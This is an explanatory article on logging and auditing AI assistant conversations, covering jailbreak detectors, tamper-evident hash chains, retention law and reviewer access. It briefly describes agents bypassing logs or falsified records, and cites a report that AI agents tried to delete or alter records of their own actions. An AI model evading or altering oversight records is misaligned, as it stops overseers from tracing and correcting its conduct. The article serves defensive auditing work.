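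More context can make a detector worse. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested a method that looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal calculations. The method reached an AUROC of 0.98 when the harmless conversations were synthetic. With realistic ones, it worked best on single turns and got worse with more of the conversation. So an operator has to test each detector with different amounts of context.

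### When a detector only measures length

Mishra and colleagues also found a serious flaw in CoSafe, an older set of 1,800 conversations. All 750 gradual attacks had three user turns and all 1,050 conversations in the comparison group had one, so a program that only counted turns separated the two groups perfectly.

The weighted sum of signals had an AUROC of 0.9999 on this set too. The AUROC fell to 0.083 when the researchers compared the same attacks with ordinary chats of three user turns. The sum had been responding to changes of subject, which are common in ordinary chats. A threshold chosen on CoSafe flagged all 120 ordinary conversations in an early check.

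Anyone evaluating a detector should therefore ask how well turn count alone would have done on the same data. If a supplier cannot answer, its figures may mean only that the detector flags people who talk to the assistant for a long time.

The path a conversation takes still gives some signal of an attack when all conversations are the same length. *PsychoPass* (2026) cut all its conversations to six turns and compared classifiers that follow a conversation's path with Llama Guard 4, which judges its content. The better path-based classifier caught 72 per cent of attacks (recall), and 32 per cent of its flags were correct (precision). Llama Guard 4 caught 24 per cent of attacks, and 43 per cent of its flags were correct. Attacks were probably far more common in this test than in live traffic, where a larger share of flags would then be false alarms.

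### How much people would have to read

Whether a rule is workable depends largely on the share of conversations that are harmful. Suppose that 500 in a million are harmful, or 0.05 per cent. For comparison, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.05 per cent of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures are only a rough guide to how common harmful conversations are, because they count messages from people in distress, many of whom will have received a good reply.

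If Corll's formula performed as well on this traffic as in his test, the result would be:

| | Conversations | Rate | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 500 | 90.8% | 454 |
| Harmless | 999,500 | 1.20% | 11,994 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 12,448 |

Only 454 of the 12,448 flagged conversations are harmful, a precision of 3.6 per cent. The same formula had a precision of 81.5 per cent in the test, where attacks made up 5.5 per cent of conversations, about 110 times the share here.

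Reading the flagged conversations at three minutes each would take 622 hours, or about 18 weeks of full-time work for one person. Reviewers would find a harmful conversation about once every 80 minutes, and they may start to skim after two dozen false alarms in a row.

Improving recall would barely change the reviewers' workload, since there are only 46 more harmful conversations to find. Lowering the false positive rate would change it far more. If that rate fell to 0.12 per cent with recall unchanged, the software would flag 1,653 conversations, reading them would take 83 hours, and precision would rise to 27 per cent.

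The operator could also send the flagged conversations to a better judge before people read them. Suppose the judge keeps 95 per cent of the harmful ones and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. People would then need 52 hours to read 1,031 conversations, of which 431 are harmful, and another 23 harmful conversations would be missed. The judge may keep more than 5 per cent of the harmless conversations, because one detector has already flagged them wrongly.

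### Estimating what the software missed

Reviewers who read only flagged conversations can find the false alarms but can't tell how many harmful conversations went unflagged. To estimate that number, they also have to read a random sample of the unflagged conversations.

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 random unflagged conversations and find nothing harmful. If a share *p* of the unflagged conversations is harmful, the chance that *n* random ones include no harmful conversation is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the usual upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. For 3,000 conversations, that limit is about 0.1 per cent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might assume its risk was zero.

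For 3,000 conversations, the limit is 0.1 per cent. The example has 987,552 unflagged conversations, so up to about 988 of them could be harmful, more than twice the 454 that the software caught. Recall could be as low as 454 / (454 + 988), or 31 per cent, and the 150 hours reviewers would have spent on the sample would not rule this out.

If the software missed 46 conversations, a random sample of 3,000 would contain none of them 87 per cent of the time. To show with the same confidence that it missed no more than 50, reviewers would have to read about 59,000 conversations and find none that it missed, which would take nearly 3,000 hours.

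The same rule applies to claims about false alarms. Mishra and colleagues rightly recommend choosing a threshold by its false positive rate on ordinary chats. Their steadier network flagged none of 1,000 ordinary chats, but they had used the same chats to choose its threshold. Even in 1,000 fresh chats, finding no false alarms would be consistent with a rate of up to 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 in a million.

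Reviewers can get more from the same hours by sampling most heavily just below the threshold. Suppose 20,000 unflagged conversations have combined scores between 0.5 and 0.7, and a random sample of 1,000 includes two harmful ones. The estimate for that band is 2/1,000 × 20,000, or 40 missed conversations, though the true number could plausibly be from 5 to 144. Part of the sample should still come from the lowest scores, because any harmful conversations in which no turn looks suspicious will be there.

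All these estimates assume that reviewers recognise harm when they read it, but doctors often disagreed about single replies. The company can also run its rule on harmful conversations it learned about in other ways, such as through the sister's complaint. These cases show what kinds of conversation the rule misses, but not how often it misses them, since many people who come to harm never complain.

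## Keeping the log complete and showing that it was not altered

An investigator who relies on a log assumes that the software recorded every turn, that nobody changed a record afterwards, and that each record matches what happened. Each assumption needs its own check. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) describes an invented firm whose agent sends emails and keeps a signed log of them. Every signature is valid, but the firm's mail gateway delivered four emails with attachments from the agent's account, and the log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have lost the record, or a person may have used the same account. The signatures can't show which of these happened, because they cover only the records that exist.

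### Finding missing turns

The simplest check uses sequence numbers. If a conversation's records jump from turn 4 to turn 6, turn 5 is missing. But turn numbers can't be used to detect a missing last turn or a missing conversation, so the log also needs a running number across all conversations. That number covers only the turns that reach the logging software. If the homework assistant's voice feature crashes before it sends a turn to the log, the next logged turn gets the number the lost turn would have had, so there is no gap.

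A company can avoid most such losses by recording turns at a gateway, a program that every request to the model must pass through. The gateway then records a new feature's turns even if its engineers forget about logging. This works only if there is no other route to the model. In *Hearsay*, a study of the records that agents leave, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 84 of their tests on a closed network whose only exit was a logging program, and no connection got out any other way. A company can get close to this by giving only the gateway the password for the model provider's service.

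The company should then compare its log with a count that someone else keeps, such as the provider's bill. If the provider billed 1,000,000 requests and the log contains 999,400, at least 600 are missing, or 0.06 per cent. If the software logged 150 requests twice, 750 are missing. Because duplicates can mask missing requests in the totals, the company should also match individual request identifiers in both directions, looking for billed requests that are not in the log and logged requests that are not on the bill.

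Losing 600 records at random would hardly affect an investigation, but losing them all from one feature could ruin it. To tell the difference, the company can work out how many records each feature would have lost at the overall rate and compare that with the number actually missing:

| Feature | Requests billed | Expected missing | Actually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text chat | 900,000 | 540 | 110 |
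| Document upload | 90,000 | 54 | 12 |
| Voice | 10,000 | 6 | 478 |

Voice has lost nearly 5 per cent of its records, so chance does not explain the loss. The same method works for accounts. Random loss would take an average of 0.12 records from an account with 200 requests. If the log covers 5,000 such accounts, the chance that at least one of them would lose five or more records at random is about 1 in 1,000. The company should also compare losses by time, which may reveal an outage, and by length. If the software rejects records above a certain size, it will lose turns from the longest conversations, which most need review.

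Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered agent records with logs kept outside the agents' own software and found that 33 of the records would mislead a reader. Nearly all of the 33 came from one widely used program, SWE-agent. When a model requested several tool calls in a single reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model for one call instead. It recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, and the finished record showed no sign of a gap.

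Zhao proves that an auditor needs some outside record. Two versions of the same month could be identical except that in one, the agent sent an unapproved email and left it out of its log. An auditor who sees only that log would have the same evidence in both cases, so concluding that a person approved everything would be wrong in one of them. A missing record doesn't prove wrongdoing, though. Zhao advises auditors to report a lost log as a failure of record-keeping and to leave open any question it would have settled.

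### Detecting changes with a hash chain

A hash chain reveals changes to records after the software has written them. For each new record, the software takes the previous record's hash, adds the new record's text, and computes the hash of the two together:

new hash = H(previous hash, new record)

These three records come from the conversation about the tablets. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters, and the chain starts from zeros because the first record has no predecessor.

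| Record | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 5: "That's a really good sign." | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| Turn 6: "It's your decision." | 3fa1 | b07c |
| Turn 7: "You deserve people who support you." | b07c | 62de |

Suppose an employee changes turn 6 to "Please talk to your doctor first." Anyone who recomputes the hash of turn 6 now gets 91e4 instead of b07c. The employee can store 91e4 in its place, but turn 7 still lists b07c as the previous hash, so the two records no longer match. The employee then changes that entry to 91e4 and recomputes the hash of turn 7, which gives 5a38. All three records now agree, and nobody can detect the edit from the log alone.

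But the newest hash has changed from 62de to 5a38. If the company sent 62de to an outside auditor on the evening of turn 7, the auditor can tell that someone has altered the log. The company therefore has to send the newest hash to someone who doesn't control the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that if the operator runs an append-only log itself, outsiders still have to trust the operator. The newest hash covers every earlier record, so the company only has to send that one. If it sends a hash each evening, staff can still rewrite that day's records before then. A mismatch doesn't show which record changed, but daily hashes narrow it down to a day.

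Some systems add a secret key to the calculation so that an outsider can't recompute the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the software detected all 500 attempts to tamper with such a chain by five methods. But the simulated attacker didn't have the key, and the staff who run a log may well have it. None of the five methods removed records from the end of the chain, and such a removal would leave a shorter chain that is still valid. A hash stored outside the company also exposes this kind of removal.

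Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a method for cases where an intruder takes over the machine that keeps the log. After writing each record, the machine hashes its key to produce the next key, then erases the old one. The intruder finds only the current key and can't reverse the hash to recover earlier keys, so they can't forge earlier records. A separate trusted machine holds the starting key and can recompute the later keys to check the log. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that nothing protects records written after the takeover, and that cryptography can detect deletion but not prevent it.

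### Proving that one record belongs to a large log

An auditor checking a single record in a hash chain against a lodged hash has to work through all the records in between. This is slow in a large log and may expose other people's conversations. A Merkle tree avoids both problems by combining hashes in pairs.

For the eight turns about the tablets, the software would hash each turn, then combine the hashes for turns 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8. It would combine those four results into two, for turns 1–4 and 5–8, and finally combine these into a single hash called the root, which the company lodges outside. To prove that turn 7 belongs to the log, the company gives the auditor the text of turn 7 and three hashes, for turn 8, turns 5–6 and turns 1–4. The auditor then:

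1. hashes turn 7,
2. combines the result with the hash for turn 8,
3. combines that with the hash for turns 5–6,
4. combines that with the hash for turns 1–4, and compares the result with the lodged root.

If they match, turn 7 was in the log when the company lodged the root, and the auditor has not had to read any other record. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million records needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a more elaborate version for a log of 80 million events. Its proofs took about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for an ordinary hash chain.

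The tree can also prove that the company has only added to a log. If the company lodged a root after turn 4, the auditor combines it with the hash for turns 5–8. If the result matches the new root, the first four turns have not changed. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies both kinds of proof for public logs of the certificates that identify websites.

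These proofs don't stop a dishonest operator from giving different roots to different auditors, a problem that Laurie and colleagues leave unsolved, so auditors need to compare the roots they receive. Someone also has to check the roots. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will check a root can alter the records it covers.

Hashes can also reveal short messages. Someone who has the hash for turn 8 could hash thousands of likely messages until one matched. To prevent this, the software can add a *salt*, a long random string, to each record before hashing it.

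Several recent projects apply these methods to AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) adds a trusted timestamp to the record of each agent session and keeps a separate Merkle log for each customer, while *Right to History* (2026) adapts the Certificate Transparency model to agents' actions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) also publishes hashes on a blockchain, a ledger kept by many parties. It protects the events it receives, but its design goals explicitly exclude guaranteeing that it receives them all.

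Dai and colleagues used a language model to examine the source code of 16 common agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

### Checking that a record is true

A hash chain protects a false record as well as a true one. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding agent's record and made the agent's software write false records. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain was valid in all 28 runs.

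The system being logged should not write its own record or be able to change it. Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI's agents tried to delete or alter records of what they had done.

Dai and colleagues kept a second log outside the agent's software and compared it with the agent's record. Entries found only in the outside log had been omitted from the agent's record, and entries found only in the agent's record had been invented or changed. The comparison exposed all 28 falsified runs. In a harder test, with rules fixed before the runs, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Careful reading is a poor substitute, since when groups of three people read another set of altered records, the majority spotted only 37 per cent of the alterations.

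The model provider's own copies, if it keeps them, can provide another way to check the log. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in that harder test, and every one matched the outside log exactly.

A second source helps only if it doesn't share the first one's errors. In another experiment, software changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the agent's record received it, so the outside log of messages to the model also recorded a pass. A separate log of the programs that had run on the machine showed the failure in all 11 runs that had one. Similarly, if the gateway's log and the phone app's log both copy replies from one database, their agreement isn't evidence that the user saw those replies.

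A company should take its record of approvals from the system that enforces them. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's chat window recorded that a user had confirmed an email, but the server that issues permissions had no record of allowing it. The chat window's entry shows only that someone using that account apparently clicked to confirm.

An accurate record of a message doesn't make the message true. Turn 7 can show that the woman wrote that she had stopped taking her tablets, but not that she had stopped.

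### Deleting content without breaking the chain

The woman may have a legal right to have her messages deleted. In an ordinary hash chain, deleting a record has the same effect as tampering with it, because nobody can recompute the hash without the text. So the company has to build the chain from the start using something it can keep after deleting the messages.

The company can build the chain from each record's salted hash instead of its text. To delete a message, it erases the text and the salt but keeps the hash, so the chain remains valid. Without the salt, the company can no longer test guesses about what the woman had written, but it also can't confirm that a copy saved by her or her sister is genuine.

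Another option is to encrypt each user's messages with a separate random key and build the chain from the encrypted text. Destroying the key makes every copy of the messages unreadable, including copies in backups, while the chain remains valid. This works only if no copy of the key survives and nobody ever breaks the encryption. Schneier and Kelsey also built their chain from encrypted records, so that people could check it without reading the records. Their keys would not suit this kind of deletion, because the trusted machine can recompute all of them from the starting key. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a log of agents' actions that erases the encrypted content but keeps the rest of the entry.

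After the company deletes a record, the chain still shows that a record existed at that point, but not what it contained. An investigator also cannot tell whether the company deleted it to respect the user's rights or to get rid of evidence. The company can reduce this doubt by adding a record of each deletion to the chain, with the date, the reason and the person who approved it.

Crosby and Wallach offer a stronger safeguard, in which each hash in a Merkle tree includes a summary of the records beneath it, such as their highest value. If that value were the risk score, a company could delete old records and prove that none had scored above 0.5. But the proof would be useful only if the scores were accurate. The conversation about the tablets never scored above 0.45, so the company could have deleted all of it and still produced the proof.

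### When outside proof is worth the cost

Computing hashes takes little processing time. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core in 2009. At that rate, a million turns would take less than ten minutes. Keeping a second log is a greater burden because of the storage it needs. Dai and colleagues' second log needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, and the way they stored it took 2.78 times as much. People also have to receive the lodged hashes, keep them safe and investigate mismatches.

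Write-once storage blocks changes and deletions for a set period. It is often a better first purchase than a hash chain because it prevents loss rather than only revealing it. However, it depends on the storage working correctly, as Crosby and Wallach note, and an administrator with enough control may be able to bypass it. It also stops the company from deleting records early, so the company should encrypt them and keep the keys elsewhere, where it can delete the keys to make the records unreadable.

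How much protection a company needs depends on who might falsify the log:

| Possible source of false records | Reasonable protection |
|---|---|
| Staff, by mistake | Access controls and write-once storage |
| An intruder or agent on the machine that runs the assistant | Capture at a gateway on a separate machine, which stores the records at once |
| Staff who run the log | Newest hash lodged outside the company |
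| The company itself | Newest hash lodged outside, and comparison with another organisation's records |

Access controls and write-once storage would be enough for most complaints about the homework assistant, because the investigator is looking for a fault and nobody is accusing the company of rewriting the log. Schneier and Kelsey consider their own method unnecessary when a machine can send every record directly to a trusted machine over a reliable connection.

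Outside proof that the log was not altered is useful when the company's honesty may be disputed, as in a lawsuit where the defendant supplies the log. The company has to start sending hashes to an outside party before the dispute, because a hash sent after a complaint proves only that nobody has changed the log since then. A daily hash sent to an auditor is usually enough. Merkle trees are worth the extra work when many customers each need to check their own records in one provider's log.

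## Deciding how long to keep logs and who may read them

Even a log that nobody can alter won't help the sister of the woman who stopped her tablets if the company deleted it a week before the sister complained. Keeping every log indefinitely would prevent this, but the company would then hold years of private conversations about illness, family quarrels and distress. An intruder could publish them, an employee could look up a neighbour's, and a court could order the company to hand them over. Risk scores add to the danger because anyone who can sort the log by self-harm score can find the users rated most at risk.

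The company can put rough numbers on this choice. Suppose its assistant has 10,000 conversations a day, and staff have noted how long after the conversation each of the last 100 complaints arrived (all the figures are invented):

| Text kept for | Conversations held at any time | Complaints that arrive in time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 300,000 | 62 |
| 90 days | 900,000 | 85 |
| 180 days | 1,800,000 | 94 |
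| 365 days | 3,650,000 | 98 |

A leak could expose every conversation stored at the time, so the possible damage grows in proportion to the retention period, while each extra day of retention brings less benefit. Extending retention from 30 to 90 days preserves the evidence for 23 more complaints and adds 600,000 stored conversations. Extending it from 180 days to a year preserves the evidence for only four more complaints and adds 1.85 million conversations.

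The table counts all complaints equally, but the late ones may be the most serious. Adam Raine's parents sued four months after his death and rely on messages going back to at least December 2024. If OpenAI had deleted all text after 90 days, the December messages would have been gone before he died in April. A company therefore does better to keep most conversations briefly and to keep those it already has reason to worry about for longer.

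### The EU's six-month minimum

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs from some systems. Article 12 of the Act requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations that may lead to a risk or a substantial change in the system, and monitor how the system works once it is in use.

Two other articles set how long logs must be kept. Article 19 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*) covers providers, the companies that put a system on the market. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work. If the homework company sold its assistant to a school, the company would be the provider and the school the deployer. Each must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and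 for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and similar institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

Most chat assistants are probably not high-risk. The category covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys, and AI for listed uses in fields such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. An assistant that marks pupils' work for a school would probably be high-risk, but one that only explains homework probably would not.

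Article 12 also does not require a log to contain every word of a conversation. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include when the system was used, which database it searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. Other high-risk systems might meet the requirement by logging only scores, versions and decisions, but their providers would have to show that these are enough to identify risks.

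These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay applies to most of the duties in Chapter III of the Act, which contains all three articles. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national oversight bodies.

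Until December 2027, then, these articles don't require anyone to keep a log for six months. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Omnibus also clarified the scope of a grace period for some systems already on the market. The Omnibus changed more than dates, so a company should check the consolidated text before relying on an article's wording.

### What the GDPR limits

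Under the storage limitation principle of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company may keep logs in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose of the logs requires. The GDPR doesn't set a number of days, so the company has to choose one and be able to justify it. Replacing the woman's name with a code such as U-88c2 does not exempt her conversation from the GDPR, because the company can still match the code to her. Her messages also concern her health, and the GDPR requires an additional legal justification for using health data.

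People can ask a company to erase their data, and it normally has a month to respond. It has to comply if, for example, it no longer needs the data, or if the person has withdrawn the consent it relied on and no other legal ground applies. It may refuse if a law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs them for a legal claim. The company would have a weak case for refusing if the woman asked for deletion before anyone had complained, but a much stronger one if she asked after a letter from her sister's lawyer.

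datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six-month minimum as a legal baseline for retention schedules. Once it applies, a company with a high-risk system can point to it when someone asks for erasure in the second month. The minimum would not justify keeping the same log for seven years, or keeping text that the AI Act never required. The company would need separate reasons for both.

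The AI Omnibus did not amend the GDPR, but the European Commission proposed separate changes to it in November 2025. A company should check whether any of them have become law.

### How long OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep conversations

If a company runs its assistant on another company's model, the supplier may have a copy of whatever the company failed to log, depending on the product. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* give the retention periods for consumers. OpenAI lets ChatGPT Enterprise customers choose a retention period, and Google does the same for businesses that use Gemini. Anthropic treats flagged conversations the same way for businesses and consumers. The consumer figures for Gemini come from Google (2025) and may have changed since.

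| Company and service | What the company keeps | What an investigator may lose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT for consumers | Chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days; longer for security or legal reasons | Anything the user deleted over a month ago |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | Chats until the user deletes them, or for a period of at least 90 days that the customer sets | The early conversations, if the customer chose a short period |
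| OpenAI, API (the service other companies' software uses) | Prompts, replies and classifier results in a monitoring log for up to 30 days; longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm | The supplier's copy, if the complaint takes more than a month |
| Anthropic, Claude for consumers | Chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; flagged text up to two years and its safety scores up to seven | Deleted chats that the classifier missed |
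| Anthropic, business products that save chats | The same periods | The same |
| Google, Gemini for consumers | Chats for up to 72 hours if the user has turned activity off; chats that a person has reviewed for up to three years, separately from the account | The link between a reviewed chat and the person who wrote it |
| Google, Gemini for businesses | Chats for a period the customer's administrator sets, or indefinitely; 72 hours if history is off | Whatever the administrator chose not to keep |

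OpenAI's API logs are kept for 30 days, so the records of a conversation's early turns can be deleted before those of later ones. If the woman wrote turn 2 on 10 September and turn 8 on 18 September, and an investigator asks for the supplier's records on 12 October, the record of turn 2 and its classifier result will be gone. The text of turn 2 may survive in the input for turn 8, which would normally include the earlier turns, but that copy may also be gone by 18 October.

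Some scores never reach that log because OpenAI doesn't store the text or results of requests to its moderation service. If the homework company uses that service and doesn't record the score of 0.81 itself, the score will be lost.

Anthropic's longer retention period for flagged conversations doesn't preserve evidence of what its classifiers missed. The conversation about the tablets, in which no turn reached the threshold, would get no extra time. If the woman deleted it, it would be gone within 30 days, and nobody could later run a better classifier on it.

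Keeping classifier scores for seven years but conversation text for only two has a similar weakness. In year three, an investigator could see that a classifier had flagged a conversation for self-harm, and perhaps that the same account had other flags, but could not check whether the classifier was right.

Deleted text sometimes survives where an investigator can't find it. OpenAI may keep a deleted chat if it has already separated the chat from the user's account. If a user allows their chats to be used for training, Anthropic may keep them in de-identified form for up to five years. Nobody could search such data for one person's conversation without linking it to that person again.

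### Zero-retention contracts

Some businesses have contracts under which the supplier stores no text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company does not keep these customers' prompts or replies after processing a request. It does keep images that may show child sexual abuse, for manual review, and has to report them by law. Without the supplier's copy of the text, an investigator depends on the customer's own log. If the customer hasn't kept one, the conversation can't be reconstructed.

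The supplier also finds it harder to detect misuse. The safety systems OpenAI had been using under these contracts evaluated each interaction separately, so they could miss a pattern spread across several interactions.

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required 30 days' retention for the company's most capable models on every platform that offered them, so customers could not choose zero retention. Businesses objected, and Anthropic dropped the requirement in September, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports.

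OpenAI chose a technical solution called Private Safety Processing. The text stays on the customer's machines, or on OpenAI's, encrypted so that only the customer can unlock it. Automated systems scan for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI only the type of activity and its severity. The customer gets the full alert and decides whether to share the text. That should work well when the customer is trying to catch a rogue user or a misbehaving agent. But if OpenAI suspects the customer itself, the customer still decides whether OpenAI sees the text.

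OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from specific customers for specific models, with written notice, when reasonably needed to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read text that its classifiers flag.

### ChatGPT logs in the copyright litigation

A court can override a published retention period. In 2025, The New York Times and other plaintiffs in a copyright suit against OpenAI obtained an order that made the company keep ChatGPT conversations indefinitely, including those users had deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers, but not the Enterprise and Edu plans. Customers with zero retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no text of theirs to preserve.

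VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that Judge Ona Wang indicated in May that the order to preserve chats was temporary. She told the parties to plan a sample that would test whether deleted chats differed materially from the rest. OpenAI argued that preserving billions of additional records was unnecessary and disproportionate. Its duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, but it kept storing some conversations from April to September, which The New York Times still wanted it to keep. A chat deleted in June 2025 could therefore still have been stored in July, even if the user expected it to be gone. OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open the stored conversations.

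The parties also fought over how many conversations OpenAI had to hand over. According to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026), the news organisations first asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, with names and other identifying details removed, and the news organisations accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI instead proposed to search for the plaintiffs' works and produce only the conversations that involved them. Wang rejected this in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her ruling on 5 January 2026.

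OpenAI argued that the other conversations were irrelevant and that producing them would needlessly invade users' privacy. Wang found the conversations relevant because they could show whether ChatGPT competes with the plaintiffs' publications, which affects OpenAI's fair use defence. Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an order restricting use of the material protected those interests well enough. He also distinguished the users, who had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, from the targets of wiretaps.

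OpenAI kept these conversations so that people could return to them and so that it could run its service, but they later became evidence about the market for news. People asking about recipes or their marriages could hardly have expected that. A company designing a log cannot predict such uses either, so the only dependable way to limit them is to store less. It has to decide this in advance, because once it expects a lawsuit, it usually has to preserve the relevant records and may face penalties for deleting them.

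Individual users' chats turn up in court too. The Washington Post found 12 public cases in two years that cited chatbot conversations, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). In one, a teenager had sued several social media companies for allegedly damaging his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained and read his ChatGPT history, including a question about what his father had meant by a remark about settlement money. A lawyer at a firm that represented the teenager said the messages did not affect the outcome. TechSpot also reports that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments in the second half of 2025, which is a small number for such a widely used service but more than four times the figure for the same period a year earlier.

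### Project Lily and two kinds of human reading

An AI company's contractors may also read logs. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, in an effort called Project Lily. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, the contractors judge whether a reply answers the question and whether it is patronising, flattering or full of emojis. They don't see usernames, but they reportedly see a summary of the user's interests and past questions, which may include a location.

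This work is quality rating, which OpenAI keeps separate from safety review, in which staff check whether a user may hurt someone. Other companies should separate them too. Quality raters need a varied sample of ordinary conversations and have no reason to know who wrote them, while safety reviewers need particular conversations, often with the user's earlier ones, and may have to find out who the user is. If one permission covers both, hundreds of raters can open the most sensitive conversations. A rater who finds someone in danger should be able to send the conversation's code to the safety team without learning the person's name.

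Users may be able to refuse one kind of reading but not the other. Google (2026) tells Gemini users that even if they turn off activity saving, it still uses their chats to protect them and the public, with help from human reviewers. This is defensible because a dangerous user could otherwise avoid review by changing a setting, but the company has to tell users about it clearly.

OpenAI's critics say it didn't tell users that people might read their chats. When 404 Media asked whether it had explicitly done so, the company at first had no answer, then pointed to a help page about human review for improving its models. Tom's Hardware found that the notice was at least two years old and that OpenAI had since changed its page on opting out, which does not mention human readers. On 16 September, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action. They allege that OpenAI misled them about their privacy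 because "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Konnath, 2026).

The notice helps OpenAI, but a notice that few people have read is weak evidence that users expected strangers to see their messages. A company that wants human reviewers to read its logs should say so where users choose their privacy settings, and list quality rating and safety review as separate purposes.

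### Permissions and recorded reasons

Under role-based permission, what someone can open depends on their job. The homework company might use these rules:

| Role | What the person can open | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Technical fields, without the text | A fault report |
| Quality rater | Redacted text from a random sample | An assigned batch |
| Safety reviewer | A flagged conversation | A flag or complaint |
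| Incident investigator | All conversations linked to an account | A second person's approval |
| Lawyer | Records under legal hold | The reference number of the hold |

The software should record who reads a log, when, which turns they open and why. For the sister's complaint, the entry might show that reviewer R-07 opened turns 1 to 8 of conversation C-20417 on 2 October 2026 for complaint 311. The entry needs the complaint number so that someone can check the reason, since an employee reading out of curiosity could also type "complaint". If staff open 412 conversations in a month and 405 of those readings match an open case, someone outside the review team should ask about the other seven.

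Waiting for approval could be dangerous when a child seems to be at immediate risk. A reviewer should then be able to open the linked conversations at once, as long as the software alerts a second person, who checks the reason the next day.

According to JetStream Security, a security vendor, Anthropic promised safeguards for the data it kept under its 30-day rule. Only a limited group of approved reviewers would be able to open flagged data, their tools would block export and download, and an unalterable record would list every access. These are good rules for any company to copy, although a reviewer could still photograph the screen.

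### What redaction misses

Redaction removes identifying details before someone reads the text. It can fail by leaving a detail in. OpenAI acknowledged to 404 Media that its filter may let some personal data through, especially in shorter chats. Longer conversations have their own problem, because they contain more details to miss. If a filter catches 99 per cent of identifying details, each independently of the others, a conversation with 50 of them still has a 39 per cent chance of keeping at least one:

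1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.39

Even a much better filter, one that missed personal details in only one conversation in 1,000, would leave them in 20,000 conversations in a set of 20 million.

Redaction can also remove too much. Suppose the woman had written, "My sister Ruth rang from the pharmacy in Ludlow about my antidepressants." A strict filter would turn this into "My sister [name] rang from the pharmacy in [place] about my [medicine]," and the reviewer could no longer judge how risky it was to stop taking the tablets. If the filter left the medicine in, people who know the family might still recognise her from her story, even without names, since few women have quarrelled over antidepressants with a sister who works in a pharmacy.

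When a company redacts names from a log, it can give each person a label, such as "sister 1", and use it throughout so that a reviewer can still follow who did what. It should redact the copy that reviewers read and keep the original under stricter access, because an investigator may need the exact words.

### Counting without reading

Staff can answer many questions without opening a conversation. Suppose the homework company introduces a new system prompt and wants to know whether it made the assistant less safe. Its software compares 50,000 conversations under each version and finds 200 self-harm flags under the old one and 450 under the new. Staff can tell from these totals that something has changed, and they can check the prompt's wording before they read any pupil's messages.

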